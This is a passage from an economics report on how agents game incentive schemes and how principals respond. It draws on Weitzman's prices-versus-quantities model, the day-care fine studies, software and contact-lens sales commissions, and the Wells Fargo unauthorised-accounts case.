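Suppose a regulator wants a factory to clean its waste water and thinks 10 units of cleaning would be best. The factory's marginal cost may be 2 higher or 2 lower than the regulator expects, with equal probability, so σ² is 4. Let *C*″ be 1. If the cost is 2 higher, the factory cleans 2 fewer units if it receives a fixed price per unit, but still cleans 10 if it is ordered to. The best amount of cleaning at that higher cost depends on how fast the benefit of cleaning changes.

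| If marginal cost is 2 higher than expected | *B*″ = −0.5 | *B*″ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reduction in cleaning | 1.33 units | 0.5 units |
| Reduction under a price | 2 units | 2 units |
| Reduction under a fixed amount | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a price | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| Loss under a fixed amount | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of the price, Δ | +1 | −4 |

If the cost is 2 lower, the factory should clean more, but the losses are the same. With *B*″ at −0.5, the factory overreacts under the price, but by less than it underreacts under the fixed amount. With *B*″ at −3, the overreaction causes a much larger loss, and the fixed amount is better. In general, the fixed amount is better if the benefit curves more sharply than the cost.

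Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so a planner should order that number instead of setting a price and hoping it produces the right number. Pollution can also have a critical point, where a little more makes a river unfit for swimming. When each additional unit brings the same benefit, the planner should set the price equal to that benefit and let the producer decide how much to make based on its own costs.

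The regulator's uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, because the producer does not respond to it under either a price or a fixed amount. But it does matter if benefits and costs tend to move together. If cleaning is most expensive when it is most valuable, a price leads the factory to clean less at the wrong time, which strengthens the case for a fixed amount.

A price becomes more attractive when many producers can share the work, because it leads those with low costs to do more of it. Suppose four factories with independent costs replace the single factory in the second case, and the regulator is as uncertain about each one's marginal cost as it was about the single factory's. If the combined cost rises as steeply as before, Δ changes from −4 to +0.5.

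Weitzman's model is about uncertainty and assumes that the regulator can observe what the producer does, but it still offers some guidance on gaming. A charge suits conduct whose harm grows steadily, while conduct that becomes dangerous beyond some point calls for a limit. Weitzman adds that a charge starts at a serious disadvantage when the exact amount is hard to measure but a pass-or-fail check is easy. A regulator can hardly measure all the pollution that seeps from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

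### What the principal knows and can prove

"Prices and Sanctions", a 1984 article by the legal scholar Robert Cooter (summarised in the magazine *Regulation*, May/June 1985), bases the choice between the two on what information officials have. Cooter defines a price as money paid for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. Doing slightly more of a priced activity costs slightly more, but going slightly over a legal limit can bring the full penalty.

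A sanction imposes a penalty as soon as someone crosses the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, so most people stay on the permitted side. A moderate change in the penalty affects few of them, but many respond if officials move the line. With a price, people weigh the cost of each additional unit, so many respond when the price changes. Cooter therefore recommends a sanction when officials know what conduct is right, and so where to draw the line, but cannot measure the harm in each case. He recommends a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best.

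A principal who discovers gaming often knows more about what the agent should have done than about how much harm the gaming caused. Even without knowing what each extra ticket costs the firm, the technician's employer can tell that nobody should close three tickets for one repair. In other cases, the right conduct is less clear. A job-training centre that kept a case open for 40 days might have been gaming the employment rate or helping a trainee find work, so the Department of Labor could not have identified the right closing date for every trainee's case.

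A restriction may be the better choice because it is easier to enforce, even when a price would be preferable in principle. Governments often restrict activities that economists would prefer them to tax, and Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that violations of a limit can be cheaper to detect than unpaid taxes. One of their examples is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A shop could evade a tax on these sales by recording them as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to examine its accounts to find out. Under a ban, any passer-by could report an open shop.

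Suppose a quarter of firms gain 10 from some activity and the rest gain 2, while each firm that pursues it does harm worth 6. If every firm goes ahead, the average loss is 2 per firm. With a tax of 6, only the firms that gain 10 would continue, for an average surplus of 1 across all firms. A ban would stop every firm and give a surplus of 0.

The tax works only if somebody has a reason to enforce it. Suppose proving a violation costs an enforcer 2 and finding an unpaid tax costs another 3, while a breach of the ban is obvious. An enforcer who values a conviction at more than 5 will pursue unpaid taxes often enough to keep the low-gain firms out. An enforcer who values it at between 2 and 5 will enforce only the ban, which is crude but better than no enforcement. Below 2, neither policy works. The government could raise the reward for convictions, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that this would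 encourage enforcers to bring false cases.

Their argument applies to rules that outsiders can check. An auditor could see from a centre's files whether it had kept an inactive trainee enrolled for more than 90 days. A rule against choosing closing dates "to improve the figures" would have described the problem more accurately, but to enforce it the Department would have had to prove the caseworker's motive.

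### The day-care fine

A penalty may work like a price. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at four in the afternoon. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay with the children, but the parents' contract mentioned no consequence. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of at least ten minutes. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill and gave none of the money to the teachers who stayed late. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers recorded late arrivals for another four weeks.

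| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The fine lacked the sudden jump in cost that Cooter associates with sanctions, since a parent who was late ten times paid ten times as much. It was also close to the going rate for childcare. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

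Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. Before the fine, parents did not know how a centre might respond to repeated lateness, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. This would explain why lateness rose gradually, as parents tested the centres' reaction, and why it did not fall after the fine was removed, since parents remembered what they had learned. Another common interpretation is that the fine turned a favour from the teacher into a service that parents felt entitled to buy.

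The study covered only ten centres in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect. They accept that a very large one would probably stop people from coming late. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, turned the experiment into a survey in which people recruited online read about a day-care centre and predicted how they would behave. People expected to be late less with a fine, and the researchers did not find the shift in moral concerns that would be expected if the fine had turned a favour into a service. But a survey can't show whether those people would leave work on time on a real afternoon, when being late may be more tempting.

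A French town got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school and holiday centres in January 2013. Late arrivals fell by about 40 per cent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine was €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, depending on family income, and parents paid nothing for a first delay of up to 15 minutes unless they were late again. Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town's announcements stressed that staff had their own families to get home to.

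The town also warned that it could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late. It had not done so by the time of the study, and it did not say how many late arrivals would lead to exclusion. Deschamps and Pénin think this uncertainty helped. That fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation that the fine in Haifa seemed to rule out any worse penalty, since parents in Asnières still had reason to fear exclusion.

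The French evidence is weaker in some respects. The study had no comparison group, and Deschamps and Pénin had to estimate the 2012 total from records at 11 of the 32 centres. Late arrivals across those 11 fell by 42 per cent between January and May, but they rose at three of them. The town also introduced the consultation, the larger fines and the threat of exclusion together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Together, the two studies suggest that a small fine can backfire if it replaces a vague threat, but they give little reason to expect this of fines in general.

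### What restrictions cost

Restrictions also prevent some good uses of the activities they forbid. At a commission of 0.2 in the earlier example, half an hour of private activity would add 0.125 to the total value, but the agent would take 1.3 hours and reduce the total value by 0.195. The employer bans the activity because it can't enforce a half-hour limit. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a ban also stops the firms whose gains exceed the harm they do. Better monitoring might let a principal replace a ban with a limit or a charge and recover some of these losses.

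Enforcement can also cost a lot relative to the problem. The town of Asnières estimated that late arrivals had cost it about €9,000 a year in overtime. To enforce its fines, it installed radio-controlled clocks, kept a signed register at every centre and sent the bills through a central office. The town considered the effort worthwhile mainly because lateness showed disrespect for the staff and might spread. A principal who judged the scheme by the overtime it saved might well have left the problem alone.

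Agents may also look for ways around a new rule. When the Mexican government restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks continued to borrow through complicated swap contracts with Western firms. The government could have extended the rule to those contracts, but a more detailed rule would have been harder to enforce, and the banks might have found another way around it.

In *Loopholes*, Jehiel and Newman (2015) explain why principals may reopen loopholes that others have closed. In their model, principals learn from what happened under earlier contracts how agents can exploit a new one. If a clause prevents some form of gaming, later principals see no examples of it and may leave the clause out. Agents can then exploit the loophole again until enough principals notice. A long period without violations is therefore weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Even if every job-training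 centre had obeyed the 90-day limit for years, the Department could not have concluded that centres would close inactive cases without the limit.

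## Changing the shape of sales commissions

Some gaming comes from the reward schedule, and an employer may be able to stop it by changing the schedule, without forbidding anything. Sales commissions are a good test of this because companies record the date and price of each sale and often pay a commission rate that changes with the salesperson's total sales.

A typical plan combines a salary with a percentage of what the salesperson sells in a quarter or a year. A *quota* is a preset level of sales at which a bonus is due or commission begins. An *accelerator* raises the percentage once sales pass a certain level, and a *cap* is the level beyond which further sales earn nothing. Economists use the term *kink* for a point where the rate changes. The count returns to zero at the end of each period, so a sale may earn the salesperson far more in March than in April, even though it is worth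 about the same to the company.

*Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) describes some of the ways salespeople game commissions. "Sandbagging" means delaying a deal until a later period. "Channel stuffing" means persuading distributors to place large orders early and keep the goods as inventory.

### What a salesperson gains by moving a deal

The economist Ian Larkin studied these incentives in software sales. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (Froeb, 2013) gives a typical quarterly schedule from an early version of the study. A salesperson earns 2 per cent on sales of $100,000, 5 per cent on $500,000 and 8 per cent on $1 million, with the rate rising in further steps to 25 per cent on $8 million.

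Suppose a salesperson has sold $600,000 of software this quarter and expects to sell another customer $500,000 next quarter. That customer would sign now for a 10 per cent discount, bringing this quarter's sales to $1.05 million and leaving none for the next. The table shows the salesperson's commission over the two quarters. In the first row, the percentage applies to all of the quarter's sales. In the second, each percentage applies only to sales above the threshold where it begins, with 2 per cent on everything below $500,000.

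| Commission schedule | One deal in each quarter | Both deals now, with the discount | Salesperson's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising rate on all sales | $55,000 | $84,000 | $29,000 |
| Rising rate on sales above each level | $25,000 | $39,000 | $14,000 |
| Flat rate of 5 per cent | $55,000 | $52,500 | −$2,500 |

Under the first schedule, the company gives up $50,000 in price and pays an extra $29,000 in commission to receive the same order a few months early. Under the flat rate, the salesperson loses a little commission by offering the discount and has no reason to hurry the customer. The general model of distortion described earlier covers only one period, so it leaves out gains from moving a sale to another period.

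### Discounts at a software company

Larkin's data came from a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large systems that companies buy to run their operations. Kwak (2014) reports in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that the data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was more than 30 per cent, which left plenty of room to bargain over price. According to Froeb, 75 per cent of sales took place on the last day of the quarter and another 5 per cent on the first day.

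A rush at the end of the quarter could have many causes, so Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, calculated for each deal how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed one quarter earlier or later. He found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices to make deals close in the quarter that paid them best, and estimated that this cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. Spread evenly over all the deals, that is $21,000 to $28,000 for an average-sized deal. Froeb notes that the total was about as much as the vendor paid in commissions.

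After running checks, Larkin concluded that the lower prices were not explained by price discrimination, the practice of charging customers different prices according to what they will pay. A vendor doing this might keep its best offers for the end of the quarter so that patient customers wait for them and urgent ones pay more. Larkin's way of comparing deals also helps rule this out, because a company setting prices to suit its customers has no obvious reason to care how close a particular salesperson is to a higher commission.

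A reader of Kwak's article, with 25 years in the industry, blamed management instead. In his experience, executives chasing quarterly results pressed staff to close every possible deal, and a salesperson could seldom give a 30 per cent discount without a manager's approval. Customers had also learned to wait for the end of the quarter. This behaviour could well explain much of the general rush, but it does less to explain why discounts varied with how much each salesperson stood to earn. His account does suggest that managers were approving the discounts.

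The 6 to 8 per cent is the cost of the mispricing alone. It excludes the value of any extra work the plan prompted, which Kwak thinks may have been worth more than the discounts. He also reports Larkin's suggestion that such plans attract overconfident salespeople, who work harder than they should because they overestimate their chances of reaching the top rates. Froeb proposes a flat commission, with the company and its staff sharing the savings. Kwak doubts that experienced salespeople would accept it, since they would assume any new plan was an attempt to cut their pay.

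Managers who used accelerating plans told researchers that they needed the plans to keep their best salespeople. Recent theory gives this claim some support. Kellogg Insight's *How Higher Pay Incentives Can Backfire* (2025) summarises a model by the economists Henrique Castro-Pires and George Georgiadis in which raising commissions for everybody can draw in proportionately more low-skilled applicants, because skilled people are scarcer and have better alternatives. A change that benefits only skilled workers improves the mix of applicants. An accelerator comes close to this because only people who sell a great deal reach the high rates. But the better staff and their extra effort would still have to be worth more than 6 to 8 per cent of revenue.

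### A contact-lens maker changes its plan

Larkin observed one plan and estimated what it cost, but a large American contact lens manufacturer changed its plan on the advice of the marketing scholars Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair.

*Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015) describes a lens company's old pay scheme for its salespeople. Each salesperson had a territory and visited doctors, who ordered lenses for their patients. The company paid a monthly salary and a quarterly commission on sales above a quota, up to a ceiling. It restarted the sales count each quarter and could change the quota based on the salesperson's results. The company could count visits, but it could not tell whether a salesperson had promoted the lenses or merely checked in with the receptionist.

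These salespeople had no control over prices, so they could not bring orders forward with discounts as the software staff did, but they could decide when to work hard. Suppose the quota is $300,000, the ceiling is $450,000 and nobody can sell more than $100,000 in the last month of the quarter. A salesperson who enters that month with sales of $150,000 cannot reach the quota, and one who has already reached $450,000 can earn no more. Both do better to save their effort, or their customers' orders, for the next quarter. A colleague at $290,000 can still reach the quota, and so has good reason to keep selling.

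Resetting the quota creates another problem, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose the commission is 2 per cent and the company raises the next quota by half of any sales above the current one. An extra $20,000 of sales earns the salesperson $400 now but raises the quota by $10,000, which costs them $200 in the next quarter. If the higher quota stays in place for two quarters, they gain nothing overall from the extra sales. Benson cites a study of a large company where quotas rose after good results more readily than they fell after bad ones.

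To estimate what this cost the lens maker, Misra and Nair modelled each salesperson as planning ahead. In the first two months of a quarter, the value of the salesperson's position is

*V*(*Q*, *a*, *t*) = max {*u*(*e*) + *ρ* E[*V*(*Q* + *q*, *a*, *t* + 1)]}.

- *Q* is the salesperson's total for the quarter so far, *a* is the quota and *t* is the month.
- *e* is effort this month, which the salesperson chooses to make the expression in braces as large as possible.
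- *u*(*e*) is expected pay for the month, minus an allowance for risk and the cost of effort, ½*de*². A larger *d* means that effort is more costly.
- *q* is this month's sales, which depend on effort and chance, and E is the average over what chance may bring.
- *ρ* is the weight the salesperson gives to the next month compared with this one.

The equation has the same form in the third month, except that the total goes back to zero and the quota changes. Effort in any month may earn commission now and bring the salesperson closer to commission later. Both benefits are small for a salesperson who is far below the quota in the third month.

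Misra and Nair could not observe effort, but they had 38 months of sales records. Demand for contact lenses has little seasonal pattern and prices were fairly stable, so they inferred effort from how each salesperson's sales changed with distance from the quota. They then estimated how much each person would have to dislike effort and risk for this pattern to be their best choice. They used those estimates to simulate how the same people would behave under plans the company had never tried, and the results supported removing quotas.

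Rigoglioso (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the company introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009. Overall revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $1 million a month, and the plan was popular with the sales staff. Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives* gives the same increase but differs on how much of the old system remained, describing a plan that "focused less on quotas" and that the company adopted with some modifications.

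A 9 per cent rise worth $12 million a year implies previous revenue of about $133 million. A new product or a competitor's mistake could move sales by that much at a company of this size, and comparing one company before and after a change cannot rule out such causes. A lucky boom is less likely because 2009 was a recession year in the United States. Misra and Nair had also predicted an improvement before the company made the change, which is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards. But the $12 million is revenue, and a more generous plan can raise revenue while reducing profit.

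The company would get better evidence by introducing the plan in some randomly chosen territories first. It could then compare revenue and pay between those territories and the rest, and check whether the slack months had disappeared only where the quota was removed. If sales rose evenly throughout the quarter, higher commissions or better morale would be a more likely cause than the end of gaming.

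A change of plan may also change who works for the company. CooperVision, a contact-lens manufacturer, later used Misra and Nair's research to measure and reward effort, and one of its senior managers told Chicago Booth that staff who disliked the new approach could choose to leave. Daljord and colleagues estimated how large such effects could be by simulating flat commissions for 58 salespeople at the company Misra and Nair had studied. A separate commission rate for each person produced a profit of $60.6 million. One common rate reduced it to $55.8 million, because a rate low enough for people who dislike risk was too low to motivate others. If the company kept the common rate but let seven people go, profit rose to $59.2 million. One of the seven was in the top tenth for sales, but that person's sales were the most variable in the company, which lowered the best common rate for everybody.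 These simulated profits suggest that even a flat commission works much better for some groups of employees than for others.

### What quotas do for effort

An employer that removes a quota may lose something useful. Benson interviewed people who design sales plans and found three main reasons for having quotas:

- A quota saves the company from paying commission on easy sales. An account manager may get most renewals with little effort, so the company pays only for those above the usual number.
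- It tells salespeople the minimum they must achieve to keep their jobs. This matters because each of them takes up a territory and a supply of potential customers that somebody else could use.
- Managers believe that a target makes people try harder, partly because falling short of it feels like a loss.

Kuhn and Yu (2025) provide field evidence for the third reason in *Kinks as Goals*, a study of small retail sales teams that could earn a lump-sum bonus and several accelerators. Teams sold more on average on days when they could reach a bonus or an accelerator, and their sales often finished right at the level that earned the bonus.

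Kuhn and Yu also found that teams tended to stop at the kinks, the points where the commission rate went up, which is odd if they cared only about money. If the rate doubles at $1,000 of sales, a team willing to work its way to $1,000 at the lower rate should be willing to continue at the higher one, so few days should end there. The likely reason, given in the paper's title, is that teams treat the kinks as goals. If so, a flat schedule could remove a source of motivation even if it paid the same amount on average. The teams' bunching also means something different from the software company's, because it came with higher sales and did not simply move sales from one day to another.

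An employer can keep quotas but shorten the period they cover. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* reports a field experiment that replaced monthly quotas with daily ones. Weaker salespeople no longer gave up towards the end of a bad month, because they started afresh each morning. Stronger ones gave up more often early in the month. Salespeople also sold more cheap items and fewer high-margin products, because a long conversation about an expensive product might leave them with no sale to count towards that day's quota. Customers returned the cheap items less often, but the company's profits still fell.

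Making a missed target feel more like a loss does not reliably help either. Another field experiment randomly assigned $66 million in bonuses at 294 car dealerships to be paid either in advance or afterwards. Staff paid in advance already have money to lose, which should make them work harder if people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* reports that paying in advance did harm.

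These experiments make it hard to recommend a flat commission for every sales force. The harm from timing games depends on how easily staff can move a sale and how much that costs the employer. Accelerators are likely to do more good in a shop, where an assistant can't easily persuade a customer to come back next month, than in software sales, where a salesperson negotiating a deal over many months can choose among several closing dates.

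### When managers have quotas too

Companies often ask sales managers to watch for gaming, but managers usually have quotas of their own, based on their team's total sales. Benson used data on 7,492 managers and 61,092 immediate subordinates at 244 companies to test how these quotas affected managers' decisions. He compared subordinates whose sales would decide whether their manager met a quota with subordinates whose sales would not change the outcome.

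Managers close to their quotas were more likely to keep poor performers and to lower those people's quotas. A poor performer may still bring in a few sales this year, while a replacement needs time to start selling, and a lower quota can give a discouraged salesperson a reason to try again. Benson estimates that managers' interest in their own quotas explained 13 to 15 per cent of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. Managers and ordinary sales staff both beat their quotas by less than 5 per cent nearly four times as often as they missed them by less than 5 per cent. Honest effort near a target could also produce that pattern, so the comparison between subordinates is stronger evidence of gaming.

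The effects may be large enough to appear in whole companies' accounts. Benson describes a 1998 study in which the economist Paul Oyer found that manufacturers' sales rose in the fourth quarter of their fiscal year. Companies in the same industry end their fiscal years in different months, so Oyer could separate this rise from ordinary seasonal demand. Annual quotas would produce this pattern, but we can't tell from company-level figures whether salespeople, managers or executives caused it.

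A company could flatten its managers' pay as well. Some companies instead change the rules by limiting managers' power over staffing, pay and prices or by having superiors review large decisions. Companies gave managers this power because a manager who knows the territory can often tell a weak salesperson from an unlucky one. A distant reviewer with the same sales figures may not be able to, so these rules can lead to worse decisions.

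Rules such as requiring approval for discounts can also deal with gaming that a flat commission leaves in place. At a flat 5 per cent, a 10 per cent discount on a $500,000 deal costs the company $50,000 but the salesperson only $2,500. A salesperson may therefore offer the discount in any quarter to end a tiring negotiation, but a superior who has to approve it may refuse. Account managers at the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet had an incentive to sell larger subscriptions, and they overstated how much their customers had used the service, which led to lawsuits. A flat commission removes the gain from moving a sale between periods, but it would still have rewarded the account managers for selling subscriptions that customers did not need.

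## Removing sales targets at Wells Fargo

In October 2016 Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, stopped setting product sales targets for its branch staff. A month earlier, regulators had announced that employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. People usually conclude from the case that the targets caused the fraud. Much of the evidence comes from the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors, whose lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents.

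### From a ratio to a daily target

Wells Fargo wanted customers to buy many of its services, a strategy called cross-selling. It measured success by how many products, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, the average customer had. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Wells Fargo redeem itself in wake of sales abuse scandal?*, that number was about six, executives highlighted it every quarter, and a programme called "Gr-Eight" aimed for eight per household.

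Head office turned this ambition into goals for the number of products sold. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, and her head of planning were responsible for the goals, which generally rose every year. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because head office expected only half the regions to meet them. Each region passed its share down to its branches. Employees could check their progress on scorecards that the bank updated daily, and regular reports ranked districts. In Los Angeles and Arizona, some senior managers called their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales.

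Bankers could earn a bonus only after reaching certain minimums, and the bonus then rose in steps. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could receive $250 for the quarter, and one who made about 11 could receive $500. Over roughly 63 working days, the second banker would have made about 126 more sales for an extra $250, or about $2 each.

Keeping their jobs was worth far more to employees than the bonus. After 2010 the bank tied performance ratings to the same sales goals, and managers often promoted the people who sold the most. Witnesses said some employees lost their jobs or had to change roles because they missed their goals, although investigators did not establish how many.

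### How a false account counted as a sale

An employee could open a second account in an existing customer's name using details the bank already held. The employee got credit for the sale only if the account contained money, at one time at least $100. Some employees therefore temporarily moved money from the customer's real account to the new one, a practice known as simulated funding. Others ordered debit cards and set the PINs themselves, or enrolled customers in online banking with email addresses that weren't the customers' own.

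The *Consent Order* of 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo's settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reports the bank's estimate that between May 2011 and July 2015 employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The estimate is uncertain because the bank identified these accounts from patterns in its data. The bureau found with more certainty that employees had opened hundreds of thousands of unauthorised deposit accounts and applied for tens of thousands of unauthorised cards. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for such practices between January 2011 and March 2016.

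Opening an account without the customer's consent was fraud, but some other sales were gaming as this report uses the term. Some Arizona managers encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts they did not need. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. The bank's staff called all of this "gaming", and its lawyers and personnel managers long assumed that the misconduct cheated the bonus scheme without affecting customers.

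The false accounts hardly changed the cross-selling ratio that executives announced each quarter. When consultants hired for the investigation removed every unfunded or suspect account, the ratio fell by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. One reason is that the bank generally closed unfunded accounts within 60 to 90 days. By then the employee had already received credit for the sale, so the goals rewarded activity that added almost nothing to what the bank said it wanted.

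### Dismissals while the goals stayed

Wells Fargo had known about the problem since at least 2002, when it set up a task force that introduced ethics training and more checks for suspicious activity. In August 2004 a manager in its investigations department reported that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The manager concluded that employees felt unable to meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they failed. The manager's memo recommended reducing or abolishing the goals and ending the threat of dismissal. It went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and the branch network's head of sales development, among others, but Wells Fargo's report found no evidence that anyone passed the recommendations further up. A memorandum that Tolstedt received that December did not include them.

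Wells Fargo continued to dismiss employees it caught opening false accounts, but this left the incentive to cheat in place, because an employee who might lose the job for missing a goal could still be safer cheating. Suppose missing the goal carries a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, and meeting it with false accounts carries a 4 per cent chance of being caught and dismissed. To make honesty safer through punishment alone, the bank would have to catch more than one cheat in ten. If it stopped dismissing people for missing the goal, even a 4 per cent chance of being caught would make cheating the riskier choice.

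Dismissals also did little to change who worked under the goals. Staff turnover in the branch network was at least 30 per cent a year between 2011 and 2015, so new recruits kept arriving and facing the same pressure. High sellers became managers and took their methods to other branches. Each year's inflated sales became part of the base for the next year's goal, so staff had to open even more unwanted accounts to show growth.

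By 2013 Wells Fargo was dismissing about 1 per cent of its branch workforce a year for sales misconduct. John Stumpf, the chief executive, took this as evidence that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. But the figure included only employees the bank had caught, and the bank dismissed a different 1 per cent each year.

The bank also tried to measure the quality of sales, and these measures were useful to investigators, but employees could manipulate them too. The bank tracked the share of new accounts that customers put money into, and from 2010 a low share could reduce a district manager's bonus. The bank's regional head in Arizona told a district manager to keep branches above the minimum of 87.5 per cent and warned of the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100 per cent. Some employees said that the quality requirements had led them to move customers' money or falsify records. Others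 entered false telephone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might give a poor score.

### The reforms

In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation of Wells Fargo's sales culture, following a first article in October. The bank modestly cut its sales goals for 2013 and 2014, but they remained unattainable. It ended its sales-ranking reports in 2014. Two witnesses recalled that the personnel department told managers around this time not to fire people for missing sales goals.

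The larger changes came after the settlements of September 2016. Five days after the settlements, Wells Fargo (2016) announced that it would end product sales goals on 1 January 2017, and it later moved the date up to 1 October 2016. The table sorts the main responses by what they changed.

| Response | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics training and dismissals | From 2002 | Enforcement of existing rules |
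| Funding of new accounts affects bonuses | 2010 for district managers, by end of 2013 for bankers | Measure |
| Lower sales goals | 2013 and 2014 | Reward schedule |
| End of product sales goals | October 2016 | Reward |
| Higher share of fixed pay, with bonuses for service and customer retention | By January 2017 | Reward and measure |
| Risk staff report to a central department | 2016–2017 | Rule about who measures |
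| Customers receive an email about each new account | By April 2017 | Rule about who measures |
| Customer's documented consent comes before a credit check | By April 2017 | Rule (a gate) |
| Federal Reserve limits the bank's total assets | February 2018 to June 2025 | Rule (a restriction) |

Ending the sales goals cut the reward for selling an extra product to zero, which can be best when rewarding a measured result draws effort away from unmeasured work. The new bonuses still depended on measures such as customer service, and the false telephone numbers were an example of how staff could interfere with a customer survey. A larger fixed salary reduces the gain from such interference, but a manager who ranked branches by survey results could recreate much of the old pressure.

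The change in supervision affected how information reached the board. Previously, the branch network's risk officer reported to Tolstedt, whose sales model the officer was supposed to question. In a May 2015 presentation to a board committee, Tolstedt and other managers reported 230 dismissals from one investigation but left out the bank-wide totals, which were 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees to its central risk department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 the next year, so the branch network no longer controlled the staff who assessed it.

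The emails let customers report an account they had not authorised. An employee could defeat this check by entering a false address, so it works best when the bank already has the customer's correct address. Wells Fargo also planned 15,000 to 20,000 inspection visits a year and hired "mystery shoppers", who pose as customers to see how staff treat them.

The *Consent Order* (2016) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, required a written risk assessment before Wells Fargo introduced or substantially revised any incentive plan for sales staff. The bank would therefore have to examine how employees might abuse sales goals before bringing them back.

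The board also cancelled, reduced or reclaimed more than $180 million of senior managers' pay and dismissed five executives for cause. Unlike the earlier dismissals of branch staff, these penalties gave the people who could change the goals a reason to care how employees met them.

### Did the targets cause the fraud?

Wells Fargo's January sales campaigns are some of the better evidence that sales targets contributed to the misconduct. The bank raised daily targets each January, while most of its staff, managers and controls presumably stayed the same. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month. Customers' finances after Christmas might explain some of the difference, but witnesses also described more pressure and worse conduct during the campaigns.

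The directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of investigations that ended in dismissal or resignation, in which employees often blamed their goals or their managers and seldom mentioned bonuses. The records were not a random sample, and people accused of fraud have reason to blame their bosses. Even so, fear of dismissal is a more plausible motive than $2 a sale. If that is right, lower bonuses would have achieved little while managers could still punish people for missing goals.

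The sales goals alone can't explain the misconduct, because it varied so much between places. California and Arizona had far more suspected simulated funding per employee than other states through 2013. Arizona's regional head had taken it from last to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure, and Tolstedt held her up as a model. The directors therefore blamed the bank's sales culture and performance management, combined with aggressive managers, and said sales goals were not necessarily harmful. They also blamed the bank's decentralised structure, which left the risk department weak. That helps explain why the misconduct lasted so long, but not why employees opened false accounts in the first place.

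Several indicators also improved before the bank abolished the goals. Dismissals and resignations for sales misconduct fell from 447 in the last quarter of 2013 to 162 in the first quarter of 2016. The share of new accounts that received money rose from below 80 per cent in 2012 to above 95 per cent by 2016. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that lower goals and closer supervision can greatly reduce fraud even if some goals remain.

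Both figures have weaknesses. The bank paused its active monitoring for sales misconduct in late 2013 and early 2014, which would have reduced the number of people it caught. It had also made the funding rate part of bankers' bonus plans by the end of 2013, so some of the rise in that rate may be gaming. The number of accounts with signs of simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013 to July 2015, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. The directors' claim that the "only way definitively" to solve the problem was to stop exerting pressure through sales goals is stronger than this evidence supports.

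If another bank had similar sales goals but little fraud, that would suggest that Wells Fargo's management or controls explained the difference. In April 2017 Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that regulators had prompted dozens of firms to examine their own sales practices. The directors' report offers little comparison with other banks. The 2004 memo mentioned two other banks that had dismissed far fewer employees after revising their sales incentives, but fewer dismissals could mean less fraud or less effort to find it.

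Wells Fargo also missed a chance to make a comparison within the bank. In 2016 Tolstedt agreed to a trial that would have stopped counting customers' second checking accounts towards bonuses, but the bank abolished all product goals before the trial began. It then changed pay, supervision and account checks within a few months of each other, so nobody can now separate the effects of these changes.

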